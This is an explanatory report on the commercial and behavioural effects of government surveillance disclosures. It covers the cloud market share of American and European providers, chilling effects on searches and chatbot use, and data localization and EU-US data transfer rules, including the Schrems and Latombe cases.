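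Microsoft's commercial cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2014, and customers' use of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rose by almost 90%. Capacity Media found one figure that might indicate that Amazon lost business abroad. Amazon's international "other" revenue grew by only about 2%, while its total "other" revenue, most of which came from AWS, grew by 37%. Capacity Media suggested that price cuts of 28–51% could explain the weakness abroad, but American customers got price cuts too. Amazon did not publish separate AWS revenue at the time, so the figure cannot show whether AWS lost business abroad.

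No publicly traded American cloud company warned investors that surveillance was hurting its sales, but a company with that problem would have had an obvious reason to play it down.

### Microsoft's German cloud

In November 2015 Microsoft announced a separate cloud in two German data centres, so that foreign customers could keep using its products without putting their data under American control. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to the data as "data trustee", and Microsoft's staff could reach it only with permission from T-Systems or the customer. If an American court ordered Microsoft to produce the data, Microsoft could answer that it had no means of doing so.

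Microsoft opened the service in 2016, stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and shut it down in October 2021. The company said that customers' needs had changed, and that a cloud cut off from the rest of its network could not offer the flexibility and range of its global services. It directed customers to new data centres in Germany that it ran without a trustee.

German customers had to pay more for the trustee version and wait longer for new features, some of which never arrived. Evidently too few thought the extra protection was worth it. This is stronger evidence than a survey, because customers had to give something up for the protection. But the two products were quite different, so we can't tell from the closure how many would have chosen a trustee if everything else had been equal.

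### Europe's market after 2017

The most widely cited figures on what European customers bought come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then held steady. The market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

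| | 2017 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cloud market | About €10.2 billion | €61 billion | 6 times |
| European providers' share | 29% | 15% | |
| European providers' revenue | About €2.9 billion | About €9.2 billion | 3.1 times |
| All other providers' revenue | About €7.2 billion | About €51.9 billion | 7.2 times |

European providers tripled their revenue but won only about 12% of the market's growth. If they had kept their 29% share of the market, they would have earned about €8.5 billion more in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the market, and smaller American and Asian firms held 15%.

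Most of these customers were new to the cloud and had not switched from a European provider to an American one. The share of EU businesses buying cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), so roughly two-thirds of today's business users started after the disclosures. They chose a provider when anyone responsible for a company's data could have read about PRISM, and most of the money went to American firms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of American intelligence decided where European businesses bought cloud services.

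Synergy's comparison has a serious gap because it starts four years after the leaks. If European providers gained customers between 2013 and 2016 and lost them later, it would show only the loss. The 2017 shares can't be used to test ITIF's forecast either, because they cover only Europe and count Asian firms together with American ones. Non-European firms held 71% of the European market that year, while Castro expected American firms to hold 75% of the market outside the United States in 2016 without PRISM, and 65% in his milder scenario.

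Synergy's numbers are also less exact than they look. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026) notes that Synergy does not disclose its data or methods and appears to leave out software sold over the internet. AWS paid for that study and might well prefer a measure that made European competitors look stronger, but both points are reasonable. Synergy has revised its series, too. An earlier release, covered in TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players*, showed the European share falling from 27% to 13%. Each version still shows European providers losing about half their share.

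Even the 15% may overstate how much business avoids American technology. European telecoms companies that entered the market mostly partnered with American providers and became "de facto resellers", in the European Commission's words. Their customers may still depend on American software.

### Signs of movement in 2026

European demand for alternatives to American cloud providers has risen sharply since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Nextcloud, a German company whose software lets organisations run their own file storage, says demand has increased fivefold since then. T-Systems reports that demand for its sovereign cloud services, which promise customers protection from foreign control, has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports both figures, but also that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still hold more than 70% of the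 European market.

In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of what Europe spent on cloud services in 2024. Copenhagen Economics points out that one of the four winning groups uses a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud.

European cloud providers' accounts do not yet show a large shift. Between 2022 and 2025, the European cloud sector grew by about 25% a year. Copenhagen Economics found that, among the larger European providers that publish cloud revenue, only the software company SAP grew faster, at 29%. OVHcloud, a French provider that competes directly with AWS, grew by 11%. The companies' rates are for worldwide sales, so their growth at home could have been faster. Most of the period also came before the recent surge in demand.

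*Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's share of the worldwide market fell by two percentage points in a year, while Google's rose by two. Together with Microsoft, they took 67% of a quarterly market of $143 billion. A decline in one American provider's share can therefore mean that another American provider grew.

Forecasters are again predicting a large shift. Gartner (2026) expects 20% of current workloads to move from global to local cloud providers and projects that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure will rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. The forecast may prove right, but many observers in 2013 thought the same of ITIF's 20-point forecast. The European Commission wants European providers to reach 30% of their home market by 2035 (Agence Europe, *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market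 share*), which would only return them to roughly their 2017 share.

If American providers do lose market share, surveillance will be only one possible cause. The European Commission (2026) also warns that a foreign government could disrupt services Europeans depend on, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's most advanced models. A company that moves to a European provider in 2026 may be more worried about losing access to its files than about surveillance.

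### How much more might American firms have sold?

American firms could have lost many customers to fear of surveillance and still gained market share, if their other advantages attracted even more. They had built large cloud businesses early, while their European rivals mostly served single countries. They also had a wealthy customer in the US government. In 2013, the year of the leaks, the CIA awarded AWS a $600 million contract. The pandemic later increased demand for online services, which the companies with the most capacity were best placed to meet.

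Market shares do not distinguish the effect of these advantages from the effect of the disclosures. Suppose that without Snowden's leaks, European providers would have fallen to 10% of their home market by 2024. The leaks would then have cost their foreign competitors about €3 billion in that year alone, but the published share would still be 15%. Fast growth makes such a loss easy to overlook. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), an article on a German data-storage news site, argues that the AI boom may now be obscuring a similar shift, because American suppliers report record sales but rarely publish separate figures for Europe.

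Lost sales are only part of the cost. Capacity Media reported that after the leaks IBM planned 15 new data centres around the world for customers worried about data held in the United States. Microsoft promised to let foreign firms keep their data outside the country, and both Microsoft and Google encrypted more of the traffic between their systems. Some of this would have happened anyway, since nearby data centres give customers faster service and encryption also stops criminals. But these measures probably persuaded some customers to stay, so the losses Forrester found were small partly because of spending that its estimate did not include.

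European providers also offered less protection from surveillance than their advertising suggested. Castro noted that German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order. According to Infosecurity Magazine, *Le Monde* reported in 2014 that French intelligence had unrestricted access to records of who contacted whom on the network of Orange, the country's largest telecoms company. A French business that left an American provider might exchange one government's surveillance for another's. That could still help a company that feared American industrial espionage, but it would do little for one that simply wanted privacy.

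A better estimate would need a comparison group. Researchers could compare American cloud sales in countries where the leaks caused a scandal, such as Germany and Brazil, with sales in similar countries where the leaks attracted less attention. If sales in the two groups had been growing at the same rate before June 2013, slower growth in the first group afterwards could be evidence of lost trust. The researchers would have to account for price cuts, new data centres and laws that forced companies to store data within the country. They would also need sales figures by country, which most providers do not publish.

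Another method, called an event study, compares the share prices of exposed and unexposed companies in the days around a disclosure. It measures what investors expected, and in August 2013 their expectations might have been little better than ITIF's guess. It also works poorly for a company like Google, whose share price then depended far more on advertising than on its cloud business.

Cloud customers could protect their data with encryption, an option that AI customers mostly lack. More than 90% of the businesses in Forrester's 2014 survey said the leaks had increased the use of encryption. A company that stores files with Amazon can encrypt them first and keep the keys, so that Amazon has nothing readable to hand over. Claude and ChatGPT normally work only on unencrypted text, so businesses that responded to their fear of surveillance by encrypting their files instead of leaving their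 cloud provider may find it harder to stay with an AI provider they distrust.

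## Do people change what they type when they think they are watched?

People who distrust an AI provider can keep using its chatbot but avoid asking about an illness or a debt. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful activity because they think someone is watching. The effect is hard to measure because the questions people decide not to type leave no record.

People who fear surveillance may express concern in surveys, censor themselves by avoiding a topic or leaving out details, or stop using a service. They don't always do all three. Someone might worry about the data Google has about them and stop looking up articles on terrorism, but still use Google many times a day.

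### Searches, page views and privacy tools after June 2013

Millions of people learned about surveillance at once through the Snowden disclosures, so three studies compared what people did online before and after them. Marthews and Tucker (2014) studied Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, and Penney (2016) studied visits to Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects*. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch (2015) looked for growing interest in privacy and in tools such as Tor, which hides a person's browsing by passing it through several computers.

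| Study | Data | Comparison | Main change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marthews and Tucker | Google's index for 282 search terms in 11 countries, 2013 | Popular search terms | About 5% less US searching for terms that might cause trouble with the government | Average for the rest of 2013 |
| Penney | Monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, January 2012 to August 2014 | Other groups of articles and all of English Wikipedia | Sudden drop of 25–30%, against 15% for all of English Wikipedia | Possibly until the data end |
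| Preibusch | Bing searches, page visits, browser settings and privacy tools, mostly in the US, May 2013 to January 2014 | The three weeks before the leaks | Up to 10% more Tor users | Weeks three to five |

Marthews and Tucker drew on a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Independent raters judged whether searching for each term could get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. Tucker had expected to find no effect, according to her summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, had expected one.

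Tucker also reported that people in America's ten largest trading partners searched less for both personal terms such as "eating disorder" and terms such as "anthrax". American intelligence has no obvious interest in eating disorders, so these users may have become warier of Google in general. The foreign result is less certain than the American one. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change as confined to the United States, though a 2017 version of the study covering 41 countries again found declines for both kinds of term. StatsChat called the American effect "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

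Google's index measures a term's share of all searches, so it can fall because other searches grow faster. It doesn't show how many people stopped searching or whether they moved to another search engine. IZA World of Labor points out that the index is also a weak basis for comparing countries, because Google can't always locate users correctly and doesn't fully describe its method.

Penney had actual page-view counts, totalling more than 81 million. He fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, a method called interrupted time series analysis. A gap between the lines indicates a sudden change in views, and a difference in their slopes indicates a change in the trend.

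Penney's conclusion that the effect lasted depends on excluding one article, the page on Hamas. Fighting in Gaza raised that page's views to 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. With the page included, views of the 48 articles dropped by over 30% and then resumed their earlier growth. Without it, views dropped by just under 25%, and after rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop, they fell by 26,000 a month afterward. Penney had good reason to exclude the page, but because the result depends so heavily on that choice, it is weak evidence of a permanent change.

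The sudden drop is better supported, though its size depends on the comparison. It was about 26% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles, but 2% for articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids. For articles on domestic security agencies, it was 19% in one analysis and 7% in another that corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months. The extra drop for terrorism articles could therefore be from 7 to 24 percentage points.

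The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figure for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices. The move to phones could explain part of the long decline, but probably not a sharp fall within a month. Other news may explain some of that fall. Terrorists attacked the Boston Marathon in April 2013 and killed a soldier in London in May, which probably raised interest in these articles just before the leaks.

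Preibusch found that people were far more interested in Snowden than in protecting themselves. After the leaks, visits to web pages about Snowden rose roughly a hundredfold, while visits to pages about privacy rose 4% in the first week and then fell below their earlier level. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the leaks, compared with a rise of 1.5 points for the British royal baby on the day of his birth. Tor gained at most about 15,000 American users.

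A three-week baseline is too short to rule out seasonal changes. Some of Preibusch's browsing data came from people who had agreed to share it, and who may care less about privacy than most. In September 2013 cybercriminals caused the number of Tor users to quadruple, which would have hidden any modest growth among ordinary users. He also measured whether people sought out privacy, which is different from avoiding sensitive topics, so his results are compatible with Penney's.

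### Why people avoid a topic but keep the service

Avoiding a topic takes no effort and usually has few drawbacks. But to leave Google, a user has to find another search engine, change a habit and perhaps accept worse results. Leaving a social network means losing contact with the people on it. Preibusch notes that, according to Facebook, trust fell after the leaks but people used the site as often as before.

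A provider may not notice that its users are avoiding a topic. Suppose one search in 1,000 concerns a government-sensitive topic. A 5% fall in those searches would reduce total searches by one in 20,000.

Some people did change services. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, increased from June 2013, in data that ran to the end of 2015. DuckDuckGo was much smaller than Google, so enough new users to transform its business could have been a tiny loss for Google. Similarly, small European hosting companies grew after the leaks, while the largest American cloud companies saw little effect.

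### What chatbot users say, and what they tell the chatbot

About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Many tell chatbots things they consider private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Even so, 47% had discussed their health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

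This gap between concern and behaviour may be rational. People also tell doctors things they consider sensitive because they want help. But patients generally expect doctors to keep what they say private, whereas Tran and colleagues' respondents tended to doubt that their chats would stay private.

The researchers based the survey on contextual integrity, the theory that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Each respondent rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the country, the purpose and whether the user had consented.

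Respondents rated the appropriateness of sharing conversations at an average of 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were 1.4 points lower when the purpose was "fighting terrorism" than when it was improving the product, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a counter-terrorism purpose is very unlikely to have made sharing much more acceptable. Ratings also did not differ detectably between hospitals and government agencies as recipients, or between recipients based in the United States and China. Sharing conversations without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking first.

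These results don't settle how people view misuse monitoring, because the scenarios described handing conversations to an organisation for some purpose, not software that looks for danger and shows a few flagged chats to reviewers. Respondents may also have skimmed some of the 30 scenarios, which would make real differences harder to detect.

Users hold some things back. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. The users were reluctant to share social security, credit card and phone numbers but more willing to reveal their preferences. Withholding these numbers helps against a thief who steals chat logs but does little against a government, which can ask the provider for the name, IP address and payment details on the account.

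University students with concerns about AI reported similar compromises in *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026). They often kept using it but changed what they told it or checked its answers elsewhere. A provider that counted only active users would not see these changes.

Many users may also be candid because they don't know the risks. DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026 and published the results as *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*. Only 25% knew that courts or the police can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, parent or doctor.

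DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in these results because it markets itself on privacy and uses the same article to promote Duck.ai, its service for chatting with AI models anonymously. It drew the sample from an online panel, set quotas for age, gender and region, and did not weight the answers. Still, the low awareness is plausible, and Gumusel and colleagues likewise found that few users read privacy policies.

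Only 14% of DuckDuckGo's respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 48% had no trust at all in the US government. Since about half of adults use chatbots, many people evidently use them without much trust. A survey of current habits can't show whether they would keep using chatbots if they knew about subpoenas.

### When someone else can see the chats

Some of the best evidence that people change what they ask when others can see it comes from South Korea. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people who shared accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, and interviewed 36 users. Most shared with relatives, friends or colleagues, who could see one another's chat histories. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats.

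Users wrote more formally and avoided questions about personal worries or their fortunes because they expected other people to look at their chats too. Some deleted chats or used temporary ones, and others opened separate free accounts for private questions. A few instead wrote prompts to impress whoever might read them.

A separate account hides a question from a sibling but not from OpenAI, so these users were mainly avoiding people they knew. Some preferred to share an account with strangers. One interviewee said that being with close friends made them "more self-conscious". Such a person may find an unknown reviewer less threatening than a colleague, while a dissident might find the reviewer more threatening.

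Song and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample doesn't represent Korean users as a whole. They also relied on what people said they did, and didn't compare the chats of people who shared accounts with the chats of people who didn't. But the interviews show that users have many ways to censor themselves without giving up AI.

### Experiments on being watched

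An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from other changes that happen at the same time. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) studied 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. They contacted each participant 19 times, each time choosing at random whether to present a description of automated data collection. Participants then rated how comfortable they felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online.

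Participants felt less comfortable when they saw more of this material than they usually did. But people who saw more of it over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw less. The effect may fade quickly, as the rise in Tor use did. Random assignment each time probably also gave most participants similar total exposure, which would make a lasting effect hard to detect. The researchers measured comfort, so participants could have felt uneasy and still searched as before.

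Festic and colleagues also summarise an Austrian experiment with 500 students, in which giving participants more knowledge had no significant effect on their behaviour. Another study they summarise, of 504 people in Hong Kong, found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook after the national security law took effect. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. People can evidently become more careful about privacy without expressing themselves less, although the most frightened may have declined to take part in the study.

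*Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot. Some could edit the transcript afterwards, either alone or with help from AI. The researchers found that people overshared and that AI-aided editing reduced the personal information they disclosed. Drawing people's attention to what they have revealed can therefore change what they share. But the researchers did not test the effect of warning people that a company or government might read the conversation.

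### What nobody has measured for AI

Researchers have repeatedly measured concern about AI chats, but their evidence of self-censorship comes mainly from users' own reports. The Korean users were hiding from relatives and colleagues, not from companies or intelligence agencies. None of these chatbot studies followed users to see whether they left a provider. No published experiment appears to have told ordinary users about misuse monitoring or government access and then recorded what they typed.

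One obstacle to answering this is that only OpenAI can count how many people ask ChatGPT about depression or an arrest, whereas Wikipedia's page views are public. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI to find patterns across conversations without researchers reading them directly. A provider could use a similar system to compare how often users raised sensitive topics and harmless ones, such as cooking, before and after police referrals made monitoring widely known in 2026. It could also compare countries. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* mentions an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, which may have affected French users more than others.

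A randomised test would give a clearer answer. The provider could show half of a group of new users a short notice explaining who may read their chats, then compare the two halves on the topics they raise, the details they include and whether they are still using the service a month later. If 1% of users normally ask about a legal problem in a given week, detecting a 5% fall in that share would take roughly 600,000 people in each half. A company with 1.2 billion weekly users could easily run a test of that size, but a university study with a few hundred volunteers could not.

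## How did governments respond with data localization and transfer rules?

Most users and businesses stayed with American providers after the Snowden disclosures, but some governments passed laws that gave them less choice. Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. The European Union relies more on transfer rules, which let companies send personal data outside the EU only if it will be protected well enough there. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements that thousands of companies used to send data to the United States. Both kinds of rule can apply to chat logs, which often contain personal data.

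### Four kinds of rule

Localization rules differ mainly in what a company may still do with the data abroad.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | The company keeps the data in the country but may send copies abroad | Russia's personal data law, since 2015 |
| Local storage only | The company may process the data abroad but must store it only at home | The Indian central bank's rule for payment data, since 2018 |
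| Ban on transfer | The company may not hold or handle the data abroad | Australia's 2012 law on electronic health records |
| Procurement limit | Public bodies may buy only from providers that meet conditions on location or ownership | The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act |

A rule that requires a local copy of data does not protect it from American surveillance, because US agencies can still demand the copy held in the United States. It also puts a copy within reach of the local police. The other rules can keep data outside the United States, although an American company may still control it. Procurement limits cover only what public bodies buy, so the woman in Lyon could keep using ChatGPT at home even if her town hall could not.

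### Russia, Brazil and Germany after the leaks

In June 2013 Sergei Zheleznyak, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, responded to Snowden's leaks by calling for "digital sovereignty" and for a law to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Parliament passed such a law, Federal Law 242-FZ, in July 2014. Since September 2015, it has required companies that collect Russians' personal data to record and store it in databases inside the country. The regulator blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply.

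Russia's data localization law is a poor defence against the NSA because companies may still send copies of the data abroad. The law also continued a policy of internet control that began before Snowden's disclosures. In 2012, after large protests against President Putin, parliament created a national blacklist of websites.

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, had a more direct grievance, because Brazilian television reported in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on her communications and on Petrobras, the state oil company. Her government added a clause to the Marco Civil, a pending bill on internet rights, that would have let it order internet companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. American technology companies objected, and the bill was already stuck in a dispute with telecoms companies over equal treatment of internet traffic. The government dropped the clause in March 2014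 to get the bill through the lower house. The final law instead applies Brazilian privacy rules to data collected in Brazil, wherever the company stores it.

German officials focused on the state's own purchases. The interior ministry told federal buyers to demand a "no-spy" declaration from bidders for sensitive contracts, two months before it announced the end of Verizon's contract. Bidders had to declare that they had no obligation to pass confidential information to foreign intelligence or security agencies. An American company subject to section 702 could hardly sign that truthfully. In June 2014, a federal procurement tribunal ruled that buyers could not use the declaration to judge a bidder's suitability, because a company's duties under foreign law do not make it unreliable. The ministry then made the declaration a condition of the contract instead.

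### China's law and the worldwide count

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as banks and power companies, to store personal and other important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. It also requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies. Castro and McQuinn argued in 2015 that China was using fear of surveillance to force foreign companies to surrender source code. Chinese authorities had tightly controlled the internet for years before Snowden's 2013 leaks, so the leaks probably gave them a better argument for a policy they already wanted.

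Counts of localization laws have risen, but they depend on which rules each organization includes. ITIF, the think tank behind the $35 billion forecast, found 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. It counted both explicit requirements and rules that make transfers so difficult or expensive that companies keep data in the country. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted only explicit requirements. It found 92 measures in 39 countries in 2021 and 100 in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of those 100 required local storage and banned sending the data abroad.

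Both counts give equal weight to a rule about one industry's accounts and a law covering every citizen's personal data. ITIF also campaigns against localization, which gives it a reason to count broadly. Even so, its figures offer little support for the idea that Snowden's leaks caused most of these laws. The number more than doubled between four and eight years after the leaks, and China had by far the most, with 29, followed by India and Russia.

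### How surveillance ended two transatlantic agreements

EU law has restricted exports of personal data since 1995. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the restriction by issuing an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. In 2000 it did so for companies that joined an American scheme called Safe Harbour, and in 2016 for those that joined its successor, Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice annulled both decisions because American surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and legal redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

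The first case began in June 2013, when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. The regulator refused to investigate, partly because the Commission had approved Safe Harbour. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which accepted that Snowden's disclosures had revealed "significant over-reach" by the NSA and referred the case to the Court of Justice.

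In *Schrems I*, decided in October 2015, the judges annulled the Safe Harbour decision because the Commission had never shown that American law limited government access to the data or gave Europeans a remedy. They did not try to establish exactly how PRISM worked. They also cited two reviews from November 2013 in which the Commission had found that American authorities could use the data beyond what national security strictly required. The leaks therefore influenced the judgment through both the Irish court's findings and the Commission reviews that the leaks had prompted. American officials objected, fairly, that PRISM collected from particular accounts and was not indiscriminate, but this did not show that American law contained the limits and remedies the Commission had failed to identify.

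*Schrems II* depended much less on leaked documents. The Irish court had heard weeks of evidence about American law, and the US government had published a good deal about section 702. The Court of Justice found that section 702 set no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners, and that foreigners could not go to court to enforce the limits in other American rules. Privacy Shield's ombudsperson, a State Department official who handled complaints, could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield decision on 16 July 2020, as Wery reported in *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !* (2020).

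Companies could still transfer data using standard contracts that the Commission had approved, but they had to check whether foreign law would let the recipient keep its promises. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transferring data under such contracts. Europeans' objections to American surveillance had by then cost Meta a large sum, even though most of its users had stayed.

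### The third agreement and the Latombe case

The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The framework relies on President Biden's executive order of October 2022 and on the Data Protection Review Court, which the order created to hear foreigners' complaints. More than 3,700 organisations had joined the framework by November 2026.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It held that bulk collection needed judicial review only afterwards, which the review court provided, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy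 Framework*.

The judges did not deny that the United States collected data in bulk, but decided the case on whether the new safeguards were good enough. The National Law Review noted that they apparently considered American law only as it stood in July 2023. They therefore did not weigh President Trump's removal of three members of the oversight board that had explained PRISM in 2014. The removals, in January 2025, left the board without a quorum. Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* reported that the court said the Commission could suspend or repeal its approval if American law changed.

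Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. His appeal, summarised on EUR-Lex, asks the Court of Justice to annul the approval or send the case back. He was still waiting for a ruling on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The appeal may not settle whether American safeguards are adequate. Because Latombe sued directly instead of going through a national court, he also has to show that the decision affects him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025), and the Court could dismiss the case on that point alone.

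A more recent threat to the agreement is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the agreement, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and demanded that the Commission withdraw it. In July, the EU's data protection board asked the European Commission to review the agreement. Schrems, who founded noyb, was preparing a new challenge in August.

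According to Duball, Commission official Louisa Klingvall replied that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access. That is true of the FTC's role, but noyb points out that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department and gets its independence from an executive order that Trump could change at any time. If a president can control the FTC, which Congress made independent by statute, a body that another president created by order looks even less secure. Nash (2025) had already described the framework as "vulnerable to shifts in Washington" in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*.

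### Whose orders can reach a local data centre?

US authorities could order an American company to hand over Europeans' data even if the data never left Europe. In June 2025, a few months after Microsoft finished moving its European business customers' data into European data centres, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

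Carniaux's answer follows from the CLOUD Act, which covers data a company controls, wherever it is stored. The testimony is evidence of a legal risk, but it does not show that the US government had obtained anyone's data. Companies can refuse or challenge orders, especially if obeying would break European law, but a customer cannot be sure that the company will win.

Moving data out of the United States may remove some of its legal protection. The NSA must follow court-approved procedures to obtain a foreigner's chats from an American provider under section 702, but it can break into a foreign company's server in Europe under Executive Order 12333, which involves no court. Moving data can still help, because the NSA would have to do more technical work to obtain it in Europe.

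Local storage also makes it easier for the government to get the data. Before localization, police who wanted records from an American company often had to send a request through the US Justice Department and wait for months. Once the data is in their country, they can take a local order to the data centre and threaten the company's staff there with prosecution. This can help police investigate fraud or murder, but where the courts do little to restrain them, it can also expose journalists and opposition politicians.

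In 2018, to comply with Chinese law, Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a data centre run by a firm owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also began storing the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could now obtain the contents of those accounts through their own legal system instead of the American one. A 2016 Russian law went further and required messaging services to give the security service the means to decrypt messages. When Telegram refused, the regulator tried to block it.

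Democratic governments also want access. India's central bank justified its payments rule by saying it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. In 2015, Germany passed a law ordering telecoms companies to keep records of customers' calls and internet connections for the police for up to ten weeks. The companies had to store the records in Germany, where foreign agencies would find them harder to reach. The regulator suspended enforcement in 2017 after a court ruled against the retention requirement.

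### The fight over European cloud certification

European officials had recognised the limits of local storage well before Carniaux testified. In December 2020 the EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a security certificate for cloud services, the EUCS. According to *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), the first draft required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied, but the Commission then asked the agency to require, at the highest security level, that no foreign law could reach the data. Providers would need European headquarters and majority European ownership, which would exclude the largest American providers.

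Seven countries, including the Netherlands, Ireland and Poland, objected in July 2022 that the agency was putting political conditions into a technical standard. France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported the ownership rule. The opposition grew to twelve countries when the agency's May 2023 draft included guarantees of the primacy of European law. The next draft, in March 2024, dropped the sovereignty requirement and left the matter to national regulators. The EU had still not adopted the certificate in June 2026.

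The certificate would be voluntary, but governments could require it for important services, so a lot of business depended on the wording. Bômont found that countries' positions mostly followed their industrial ties. The Dutch and Polish governments had agreements with large American providers, while many French companies had spent heavily to meet a similar French standard. Countries near Russia instead wanted the best available protection against Russian hackers, which American firms often sold. Supporters of the ownership rule pointed to American intelligence practices, but all the governments knew about those, so they cannot explain the disagreement.

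### What would the 2026 proposal mean for AI services?

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The act would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and require almost all public bodies to buy services of at least level 1. National governments would decide which sensitive activities need a higher level. The table draws on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

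| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU-based provider, with its equipment and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU, an independent audit, and measures that prevent foreign access to customer data | Yes, if it satisfies the auditor |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
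| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software | No |

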